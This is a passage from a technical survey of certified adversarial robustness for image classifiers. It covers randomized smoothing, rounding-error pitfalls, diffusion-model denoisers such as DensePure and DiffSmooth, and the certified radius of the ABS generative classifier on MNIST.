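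Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the label got k of n votes, this bound is the value of p_A at which k or more votes would occur with probability exactly α. Step 2 needs new samples because the winning label's lead in a small vote is partly due to chance, and counting the same votes again would overstate p_A. If step 1 picks the wrong label, the algorithm will almost certainly abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and the label gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes. The lower bound is 0.989 and the radius is 1.145, slightly less than the 1.163 it would be if p_A were known to be 0.99. If the label gets 99 of 100 votes, the bound drops to 0.911 and the radius to 0.67.

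The radius is finite even if all n votes agree, because the lower bound is then α^(1/n), which is less than 1. For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Ten million votes would raise this limit only to about 4.8σ.

Each run of the algorithm returns a false certificate with probability at most α. Repeating a failed run with fresh noise until it succeeds would break this guarantee, because every attempt adds another chance of error. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for false certificates across a whole test set. If the algorithm certifies 49% of 500 images with the right label at α = 0.001, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least 48.2% with 99% confidence.

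### What the certificate assumes and covers

The theorem requires Gaussian noise with the stated σ, and the sampling bound requires independent votes. The base classifier may be a network of any size or design, and may even be random, but its answers must not depend on earlier calls. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a program that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. A test of 100,000 votes would certify a large radius for the answer 0, but the certificate would be wrong once the program switched to 1.

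As with interval bounds and Lipschitz constants, the proof assumes nothing about the data.

The certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of the image. An attacker may still be able to change the base network's answer with a tiny perturbation when no noise is added, so the deployed system has to take the vote too.

A deployed system usually takes far fewer votes than the certification algorithm does, and abstains if the result is too close. With 100 votes per image, the ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues tested at σ = 0.25 was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 votes it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force a deployed system to abstain by pushing the input almost to the edge of the certified ball. In the example with p_A = 0.99, a perturbation of length 1.1 can reduce the share of A to 55%. The ideal vote still returns A, as the certificate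 guarantees, but a system that takes 100 votes would usually abstain.

### Accuracy lost to noise

The vote is useful only if the base classifier can classify noisy images accurately. On a 224 × 224 colour image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of 194, more than a hundred times the usual certified radii. A network trained only on clean images does poorly on such inputs, so Cohen and colleagues added noise with the same σ during training.

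The table shows their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The column for radius 0 is the ordinary accuracy of the vote.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the classifier mislabel more images. The zeros occur because no certified radius can exceed 3.8σ, which is 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

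Smoothing was the first method to give useful certificates on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Ordinary accuracy was 67%, 57% and 44% respectively, and it varied because each radius needed a different σ. Later work recovered much of the lost accuracy by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

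### The cost of sampling

With 100,000 votes, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card in 2019. Hu and colleagues, whose LipNeXt network gives deterministic certificates, object to smoothing's computing time and its failure probability. They consider even a 0.1% failure probability too high for security-critical uses, and argue that lowering it would require many more samples.

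The last objection is weak, and less serious than the one about running time. With 99,000 of 100,000 votes and σ = 0.5, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the radius only from 1.145 to about 1.13. The limit for unanimous votes falls from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy barely depended on α.

Several methods reduce the amount of sampling. According to the survey of earlier work in *RRISE* (2026), some give easy inputs fewer samples than ambiguous ones, and others reuse results from a related classifier, but all of these still need sampling for each input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling of noisy images with a calculation on the low-dimensional space of class probabilities. It reports nearly a tenfold saving on CIFAR-10 and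 ImageNet, speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, and no need to train with noise. Such a shortcut preserves the guarantee only if it yields a valid lower bound on p_A. An accurate estimate is not enough, as with CLEVER's estimates of the Lipschitz constant.

### Large images and ℓ∞ perturbations

An ℓ2 ball of radius r contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. A full-size ImageNet input has d = 150,528, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255. To certify 8/255 this way, we would need an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that radius requires noise with σ = 3.2, while pixel values run from 0 to 1.

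Changing the noise distribution would not help much. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that, for a fixed gap between the top two classes, any distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier needs a variance at least proportional to dε² in 99% of the pixels. They conclude that on large enough images the noise must hide the content. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar result and finds that Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on d.

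Whether noise obscures an image's content depends on how redundant the extra pixels are. Cohen and colleagues consider an image whose width and height have both doubled. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a classifier that does this can tolerate twice the σ and certify twice the ℓ2 radius. Since √d has also doubled, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires σ to grow in proportion to √d. The construction works only because the classifier ignores the added detail.

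Real classifiers seem to do worse than this. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that p_A is nearly constant across datasets, so the ℓ2 radius stays about the same on larger images and the ℓ∞ radius shrinks.

### A second noise distribution

The dimension limits apply to certificates that must hold for every base classifier with a given p_A. Double sampling avoids them by also counting votes under a second noise distribution, for example the original one restricted to its shorter noise vectors. If f almost always returns A for short noise, its mistakes must lie further out. The half-space classifier in the standard proof also makes mistakes at short distances, so the second measurement rules it out, and the worst remaining classifier permits a larger radius.

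Suppose that, in the ideal case, a fixed share of the noise vectors are shorter than some length, and f never errs on those vectors. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that the certified ℓ2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d, if the noise distribution favours shorter vectors than a Gaussian does. For ImageNet, that would be 7.8σ. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius no longer shrinks as images grow.

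Sampling removes most of this gain, because no finite number of votes can show that an error probability is exactly zero. In the experiments, the team split 100,000 votes evenly between the two distributions and allowed each estimate a failure probability of α/2. For networks trained with added noise, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2 rose from 25.5% to 34.1% on MNIST, from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet. All these figures use the special noise distribution. The team acknowledges that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the best training methods did as well or slightly better, and suggests that training designed for double sampling might change this.

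In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead split the image into two smaller ones, with m and n coordinates, and smooth each separately. They argue that the largest ℓ2 radius smoothing can certify shrinks as 1/√d, and that with their method it shrinks as 1/√m + 1/√n. If the two smaller images are the same size, the new bound also shrinks as 1/√d, but with a larger constant.

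### Rounding errors

Rounding can invalidate certificates from smoothing far more severely than those from interval bounds or Lipschitz constants. Voráček and Hein demonstrate this with a classifier of a single number x. It returns 1 if computing (x − a) + a in floating-point arithmetic, with a = 210/255, gives exactly x, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1.

A noisy copy of a is the rounded sum of a and some number, so it almost always passes the test. Noisy copies of 0 pass 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the smoothed classifier returns 1 at a with a certified radius of 1.26, but it returns 0 at the input 0, which is only 0.82 away. The more common Clopper–Pearson bound would give an even larger false radius of 1.9.

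The proof relies on the overlap between the noise distributions around two nearby inputs. In floating-point arithmetic, the lowest digits of a noisy value retain a little information about the original value. Combined over the thousands of coordinates in an image, this information can make the two distributions almost disjoint. Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that had a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 3, yet every one of these images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use such a classifier to deceive a regulator, much as car makers programmed diesel engines to recognise emissions tests.

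*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports a different kind of false radius, found for linear classifiers and a conventionally verified network. The attack looks for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius, sometimes by a margin in the thirteenth decimal place. It succeeded on up to 23% of MNIST images for a linear classifier, without tampering with the model. The paper recommends interval arithmetic over subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius, which is unreliable because the size of the error depends on the model and the data.

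A safety margin would not help against the smoothing attack either, but Voráček and Hein provide a sound sampling procedure that assumes only access to a fair coin. For inputs with a fixed set of possible values, such as digital images, it takes essentially no extra time. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the sound certificates were very similar to the usual ones. The danger seems to come mainly from classifiers built to exploit rounding, but the sound procedure adds so little time that there is little reason not to use it.

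### Average certified radius as a metric

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting misclassified inputs as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using this metric. They found ten papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that adapted the base model and claimed the best results so far. Seven based that claim only on the average radius, and their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

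They object mainly that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high average certified radius. If a classifier always returns the same label, every vote is unanimous, so its certified radius grows without limit as the number of samples increases. With σ = 1 and two equally frequent classes, this constant classifier averages 0.565 with 50 samples per input, 0.750 with 100 and 0.913 with 200. A classifier with p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every input averages 0.544, 0.756 and 0.909. With 100,000 samples, the constant classifier averages 1.9, while the better classifier cannot exceed 1.28.

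The same distortion affects real classifiers, though the constant classifier is an extreme case. Because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to about 0.78 on a hard one. Raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing to the average.

Sun, Mao and colleagues found that newer training methods had raised p_A on easy images and lowered it on hard ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, CAT-RS raised the average radius from 0.562 to 0.757 compared with plain training on noisy images. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 23.7% to 38.5%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 68.7% to 62.3%. To show how easy it is to exploit average radius as a metric, the team discarded hard images partway through training, showed the network easy ones more often, and searched for the noise most likely to fool it. This gave an average radius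 of 0.760, the highest of all the methods compared, but an ordinary accuracy of only 59.3%.

The team acknowledges that the gains at large radii are real, but argues that a single average hides their drawbacks. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ, or the whole distribution of p_A when the number of samples may vary.

### Choosing the noise level for each input

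A fixed σ forces a choice between accuracy at small radii and the ability to certify large ones, although the best σ differs from image to image. Letting σ vary freely with the input would invalidate the proof, because an attacker could then change σ by changing the image. Some earlier methods avoided this by storing a region of constant σ around each test input, but their prediction for one input then depended on the inputs that came before it.

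Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that σ has to be constant only within the certified ball. Within such a ball, σΦ⁻¹(p_A) still has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the usual argument applies. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

A second use of smoothing establishes that σ is constant around the input. One network chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, by a vote over noisy copies of the input, and this choice has a certified radius R_σ. A second network then classifies the input by a vote with the chosen σ, which gives a radius R_c. The final radius is the smaller of the two, so if R_σ = 0.9 and R_c = 1.2, it is 0.9. Each step has a failure probability of α/2, so the total is at most α. Splitting α barely reduces R_c. With σ = 1, 100,000 samples and 99% of the votes, it falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

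The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with 10,000 samples per vote. All the classifiers use a diffusion model to remove noise. Multiscale is an earlier method that always uses the largest σ for which it can certify the input. Fine-tuning means further training for the varying noise levels, applied to the classifier in the dual method and to the denoiser in Multiscale.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
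|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, no fine-tuning | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The fine-tuned dual method beats Multiscale by 3 to 7 points at the middle radii but trails it by 8 points at a radius of 2. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, it scores 45.3% against Multiscale's 39.2%.

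The dual method compares less favourably with a fixed σ. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 does better than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5, even without fine-tuning, and σ = 1.0 does better at 2. On CIFAR-10, a fixed σ of 0.25 reaches 57.0% at a radius of 0.5. The dual method's advantage is that one classifier gives useful certificates over the whole range, whereas σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at a radius of 2. Someone who knows in advance which radius matters would still do better with a fixed σ in most of these cases.

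Varying σ also takes more computation. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing on the same graphics card. For ImageNet, finding the best σ for each training image took about 5,400 GPU-hours. On CIFAR-10, however, Sun and colleagues found that using only a fifth of the training images for this step would lose little accuracy.

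## Diffusion models as denoisers in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies little for a classifier trained only on clean images, because noise makes its predictions erratic and keeps p_A, the winning label's share of them, low. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Denoised Smoothing* by smoothing ordinary image classifiers. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 12% and a certified accuracy of 4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

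Training the classifier on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues did, takes a lot of computation for a large classifier, and it is impossible for someone who can only send images to a commercial service. Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of the classifier. This is a second network that receives a noisy image and estimates the clean one. The base classifier in the vote is then the pair:

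f(x + ε) = classifier(denoiser(x + ε)).

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies to a denoiser followed by a classifier without a new proof. The guarantee covers only the majority vote of this combination over noisy copies of the input, not the original classifier on its own.

The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender has added from a known distribution. Some earlier defences tried to filter out the attacker's perturbation itself, and stronger attacks soon broke them.

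Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level σ. One training loss was the squared distance between the denoised and clean images. Another, the stability loss, penalised the denoiser when the classifier's output for the denoised image disagreed with its label for the clean one. The stability loss requires gradients from the classifier, so when they could only query the classifier, they trained the denoiser with other networks in its place. On ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33% with access to the classifier's weights and to 31% without it. Training the classifier itself on noisy images gave 52%.

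### A single step of a diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a published diffusion model, and trained nothing themselves in the basic version. The only technical difficulty is that smoothing and diffusion models add noise differently. Smoothing produces x + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise. A diffusion model is trained on images of the form

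√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z,

where α_t is a known constant that shrinks as the timestep t, and with it the amount of noise, increases. Multiplying the smoothed image by √α_t gives the right form if α_tσ² = 1 − α_t. For each noisy copy, the method therefore does the following:

1. Find the timestep t at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ².
2. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once, at timestep t, to estimate the clean image.
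4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary classifier.

Diffusion models usually expect pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the standard 0 to 1. Noise with σ = 0.5 on the standard scale therefore becomes σ = 1 for the diffusion model, which gives α_t = 0.5 and a scaling factor of √α_t ≈ 0.71.

A diffusion model normally generates an image in many steps, adding a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate when the model denoised images in a single step. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the full process adds sharp details that can turn the object into something else. The fresh noise seems to be a large part of the problem. With a sampler that adds none, running the model 35 times per image gave higher accuracy than running it once. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, one classifier's accuracy on denoised images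 rose from 50.8% to 54.0%, and another's from 35.8% to 53.8%.

The method uses the diffusion model as a plain denoiser, so it is not obvious why it should beat a denoiser built for the purpose. Learning to remove other amounts of noise evidently helps. Carlini and colleagues trained diffusion models on restricted ranges of noise. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, a model trained only at that noise level led to a classification accuracy of 60.1%, compared with 72.3% for one trained on the full range.

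On ImageNet, the method had a certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. At a radius of 3, its certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model fills in content that belongs to another class.

### Why the certificate does not depend on the denoiser

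The smoothing proof treats the rescaling, the denoiser and the classifier as a single function from noisy images to labels. It holds even if the denoised image doesn't resemble the original, or if the diffusion model's learned distribution differs from the real one. The denoiser affects p_A, but the certification algorithm estimates p_A by sampling the whole pipeline, so the estimate includes the effect of any denoising errors. The learned distribution therefore affects how many inputs the method can certify with the right label, and at what radius, but not whether a certificate is valid.

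In an extreme case, a denoiser returns the same grey square for every input, so the label never changes. The certificates are true, but the label is right for only about one ImageNet image in a thousand. In a more realistic case, Carlini and colleagues applied a denoiser trained only for σ = 0.25 to CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, and classification accuracy was 16.2%. Smoothing this pipeline would give few correct labels, but its certificates would still be valid.

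The same holds if someone has tampered with the denoiser. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) report in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* that a tampered diffusion model reduced certified accuracy by over 40%. This loss is serious, but it does not make the remaining certificates false.

Rounding is an exception. The denoiser is part of the base classifier, so a maliciously designed one could in principle exploit floating-point errors to produce false certificates, unless the defender uses Voráček and Hein's sound sampling procedure.

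The usual conditions for smoothing still apply, and an updated diffusion model needs new certificates. A radius computed for pixel values from −1 to 1 must also be halved for images on the usual scale of 0 to 1, or every certified radius will be twice as large as it should be.

### DensePure

Diffusion models can also perform adversarial purification, which cleans an input without a vote over noisy copies. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *DensePure* that purification has worked well against existing attacks but comes with no guarantee. Their method keeps the smoothing vote and changes how the diffusion model reconstructs each noisy copy.

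Suppose y is a noisy copy and p is the distribution of clean images. Xiao and colleagues prove that an ideal diffusion model, run backwards from y through all its steps, returns a clean image x with a probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − y‖₂²/(2σ²)).

Likely results are therefore images that are both common in the data and close to y. A single denoising step instead approximates the average of these images, so its output is blurry.

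If 60% of the plausible reconstructions of y are cats and 40% are dogs, their average may resemble neither. A majority of 40 random reconstructions will be cats about 87% of the time. If every noisy copy were like y, voting over 40 reconstructions instead of classifying one would raise p_A from 0.6 to 0.87 and the certified radius from 0.25σ to 1.13σ. But when the wrong class is slightly more likely, voting makes the classifier choose it more often.

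DensePure reconstructs each noisy copy 40 times, using ten denoising steps each time, and takes the most common label. This label counts as one vote in the certification algorithm. Counting the 40 labels separately would invalidate the confidence bound, because labels from the same noisy copy are not independent.

The experiments fit this explanation. When Xiao and colleagues used only one reconstruction, taking more steps lowered certified accuracy, as Carlini and colleagues had found for ordinary accuracy. With a vote over several reconstructions, more steps raised certified accuracy. The benefit of adding reconstructions levelled off at about 40.

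They also analyse an idealised denoiser that always returns the single most likely clean image. It prefers a clean image x₀ to another, x₀′, if

(y − x₀)·(x₀′ − x₀) < σ² log(p(x₀)/p(x₀′)) + ‖x₀′ − x₀‖₂²/2.

If the two images are 2 apart and equally common, the boundary lies 1 from each. With σ = 0.5, making x₀ about 7.4 times as common moves the boundary to 1.25 from x₀ and 0.75 from x₀′. This makes typical images more robust and unusual ones less so. The result cannot certify real images because that would require the true p, which nobody knows. DensePure's certificates come from ordinary smoothing instead.

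DensePure's main drawback is the amount of computation, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. It runs the diffusion model 400 times on each noisy copy instead of once. On the graphics card used to test DiffSmooth, the next method, denoising 10,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image with one run each took 553 seconds. At that speed, DensePure would need about 61 hours per image.

### DiffSmooth

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *DiffSmooth* that the diffusion model accounts for nearly all the computing time. Classifying 10,000 denoised copies with a ResNet-50 took only 11 seconds. They therefore run the diffusion model once per noisy copy and the classifier several times.

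After the single denoising step, DiffSmooth makes 21 copies of the denoised image and adds a little new noise to each. A classifier trained on noisy images assigns class probabilities to each copy, and the class with the highest average probability gets one vote. Using 21 copies instead of one raised the time per ImageNet image from 564 to 776 seconds.

DiffSmooth adds noise to images after denoising them because its classifier is trained on noisy images. Such classifiers are more stable than ordinary ones but do badly on denoised images. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, feeding them denoised images directly gave a certified accuracy of at most 29.6% at a radius of 1, while DiffSmooth reached 48.2%. The extra noise does not help without the diffusion model, because it only adds to the noise already in the image.

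Zhang and colleagues also limited DiffSmooth to 10,000 classifier runs per image, the same number as the method of Carlini and colleagues. They used 2,000 noisy copies with five runs each, so the diffusion model ran a fifth as often. With BEiT, a large image classifier, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was still 60.0%, compared with 54.3% for the older method. At a radius of 1.5, the lead was only two points. With 2,000 votes, the certified radius cannot exceed 2.7σ, so σ = 0.5 no longer reaches 1.5 and the noisier σ = 1 has to be used.

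### The effect of extra training data

The classifiers in these experiments differ in size and training data, which makes it hard to tell how much the diffusion model contributes. The BEiT classifier that Carlini and colleagues used was trained on a much larger collection of photographs than ImageNet's usual training set, while most of the earlier methods in their comparison used no extra data. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, using the best σ for each radius. The first six rows come from Zhang and colleagues and the last two from Xiao and colleagues, who reran the one-step method.

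| Classifier | Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Trained on noise, no denoiser | 66.4 | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| | One-step diffusion | 67.4 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| | DiffSmooth | 66.2 | 57.8 | 44.2 | 36.8 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| BEiT | Trained on noise, no denoiser | 82.0 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| | One-step diffusion | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
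| | DiffSmooth | 83.8 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
| BEiT | One-step diffusion, second run | 82.0 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| | DensePure | 84.0 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |

With the same classifier, one-step denoising is about as good as training on noise at small radii and somewhat worse at large ones. Most of the 14-point improvement at 0.5 therefore seems to come from the larger classifier and its training data. The diffusion model is convenient because it removes the need to retrain the classifier. DiffSmooth improves on both approaches by a clear margin, but it needs a noise-trained classifier as well as the diffusion model.

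DensePure has the highest figures in the table, but they don't show that it is better than DiffSmooth. The two results for one-step diffusion differ by up to nine points, although both teams used the same kind of diffusion model and classifier. DiffSmooth gained more than DensePure at every radius from 0.5 to 3 except 2.0 when each is compared with the one-step result in its own group of rows. DiffSmooth also needs far less computation.

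Carlini and colleagues separated the effects more cleanly on CIFAR-10 by comparing a classifier trained only on that dataset with one pretrained on a larger dataset. At a radius of 0.5, the first had a certified accuracy of 55.7% and the second 63.0%. After further training on denoised CIFAR-10 images, the first reached 63.8% and the second 65.5%. Adapting the classifier to the denoiser thus recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on less data.

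DensePure also outperforms one-step denoising when the classifiers are trained only on the standard datasets. With σ = 0.25, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 from 37% to 50% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 61% on ImageNet.

### Covariate shift after denoising

Further training helps because denoised images differ systematically from the clean images on which the classifier was trained. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace the difference to errors in estimating the noise. If z is the noise that smoothing added and ẑ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the denoised image is

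x + σ(z − ẑ).

The classifier therefore receives the clean image plus an error multiplied by σ. This change in the input distribution is called a covariate shift. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ.

Carlini and colleagues had already trained classifiers on images that were randomly noised and then denoised. Hedayatnia and colleagues also start with random noise, but move it one gradient step in the direction that increases the classifier's error after denoising, and train the classifier on the resulting image. They leave the diffusion model unchanged. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise, so the smoothing theorem applies.

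The table gives their certified accuracies in per cent. All three rows use the same classifier design on each dataset.

| Further training of the classifier | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 45.2 | 23.0 | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| With random noise | 69.6 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| With harmful noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

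Random noise accounts for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10, and harmful noise adds at most six points. The ImageNet results are less certain because they come from only 100 test images, compared with 500 for CIFAR-10. Each ImageNet figure has a standard error of three to five points.

Hedayatnia and colleagues report that SmoothAdv, an older method that trains the classifier on adversarial examples and uses no denoiser, still does better on CIFAR-10 at small radii, with a certified accuracy of 74.9% at 0.25 and 63.4% at 0.5. But these figures match those that Carlini and colleagues list for a version of SmoothAdv trained with extra data. For the version without extra data, Carlini and colleagues list 67.4% and 57.6%, both lower than the new method's results. On MNIST, methods without a denoiser lead at small radii, reaching up to 99.0% at 0.25, compared with 95.4% for the new method. At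 1.25, the best version of the new method reached 92.0%, compared with 89.8% for further training with random noise.

### Combining specialised classifiers

One diffusion model can remove many amounts of noise, which is convenient for the dual method of Sun and colleagues, in which σ varies with the input. That method can also choose between classifiers, because the proof holds even if the base classifier changes with σ.

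Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two specialists: a diffusion-denoised classifier adapted to σ = 0.25, and an existing model for σ = 1.0 with the best known results at large radii. A smoothed network selected one of them for each image. The combination gave a better trade-off between accuracy and radius than the same method with a single unadapted classifier. Better specialists would probably improve the results further, but the combination can never certify more than the chosen specialist does.

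## Classifiers built from learned class distributions

A generative classifier labels an input by comparing the learned class distributions, so a certificate has to cover this comparison. This differs from using a diffusion model only to remove noise, where an ordinary classifier still assigns the label.

### Analysis by Synthesis

An early example is Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), a classifier for MNIST digits that Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) presented in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. It has ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. A variational autoencoder is a generative model with two networks. The decoder turns a short code z, here eight numbers, into an image G(z), and the encoder estimates which codes could have produced a given image. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), on the assumption that codes follow a standard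 Gaussian distribution and that a real image is G(z) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every pixel.

The encoder is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker could fool it. Schott and colleagues therefore use it only in training. To classify an image x, ABS searches each digit's codes directly. Leaving out constants that are the same for every digit, the score of class c is

s_c(x) = max over z of [−‖G_c(z) − x‖₂²/(2σ²) − ‖z‖₂²/2].

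The first term rewards a close reconstruction, and the second penalises unusual codes. For each digit, the program tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. It then chooses the digit with the highest score.

ABS also handles meaningless images better than most networks, which can label random noise with high confidence. It adds a small constant to every class's exponentiated score before converting the scores to probabilities. An image that fits no digit then gets nearly equal probabilities for all ten. The constant does not change the order of the classes, so it does not affect the certificate.

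### Deriving the certificate

The score depends on x only through its distances to images the decoders can generate, and a perturbation of length r changes each of these distances by at most r. Let z* be the best code for the predicted class, and let a be the distance from x to the reconstruction G(z*). Let d be the distance from x to the nearest image that any other class's decoder can generate.

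After the perturbation, the predicted class can still use the code z*, whose reconstruction is now at most a + r away. Its score is therefore at least

−(a + r)²/(2σ²) − ‖z*‖₂²/2.

Every image from a rival class is still at least d − r away, and the penalty on the rival's code is at best zero. For r up to d, a rival's score is therefore at most

−(d − r)²/(2σ²).

The label cannot change while the lower bound exceeds the upper one, which means

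(d − r)² − (a + r)² > σ²‖z*‖₂².

The left side factors into (a + d)(d − a − 2r), so the certified ℓ2 radius is

r = (d − a)/2 − σ²‖z*‖₂²/(2(a + d)),

or zero if this is negative. Schott and colleagues derive the same two bounds, but the formula they print for the radius does not follow from them. It contains d where the algebra gives d², and it subtracts a KL term that should be added. This looks like a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about which formula produced the published radii.

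For example, if a = 2, d = 5, ‖z*‖₂ = 2 and σ² = 0.5, the radius is 1.5 − 2/14, or about 1.36. On the original image, the predicted class scores −4 − 2 = −6 and no rival scores above −25. At a distance of 1.36, the lower bound on the predicted class's score has fallen to −13.3, and the upper bound on the rivals' scores has risen to the same value.

The bound assumes that one perturbation can move the image x straight away from its own reconstruction and straight towards a rival's, which is possible only if x lies on the line between them. If the directions from x to the two reconstructions are at right angles, each class can generate only one image, and we ignore the code penalty, then the boundary is the plane halfway between the reconstructions. This plane is 21/(2√29) = 1.95 from x, while the formula gives 1.5. Schott and colleagues note that using the same perturbation in both bounds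 might give a larger radius.

### The search has to find the global minimum

A poor search for z* does not invalidate the radius, because any code for the predicted class gives a valid lower bound on its score. But if the search for d misses the rival image closest to x, it overstates d and hence the radius. In the example, finding an image at distance 6 instead of the one at distance 5 would raise the claimed radius from 1.36 to 1.88.

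Schott and colleagues explicitly assume that they can find the global minimum. They argue that their estimates are very close to it in practice, because the search space is smooth and has only eight dimensions, and the program samples many starting points. This argument is plausible but not a proof. A grid with three values per coordinate would already have 6,561 points, so 8,000 random codes cover the space thinly. A sound certificate would need a proven lower bound on d, which one could seek, for instance, by dividing the code space into boxes and propagating each box through the decoder with interval bounds.

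Even if d were exact, the proof would not cover the real program, because the theorem assumes a classifier that always finds the best code for every class. The program might find a good code for the original image but miss it for a perturbed one, and then return a different label inside the certified ball.

The proof does not require accurate densities, so the certificates would still be valid if the autoencoder for the digit 4 had learned to generate 9s.

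### Certified and measured robustness on MNIST

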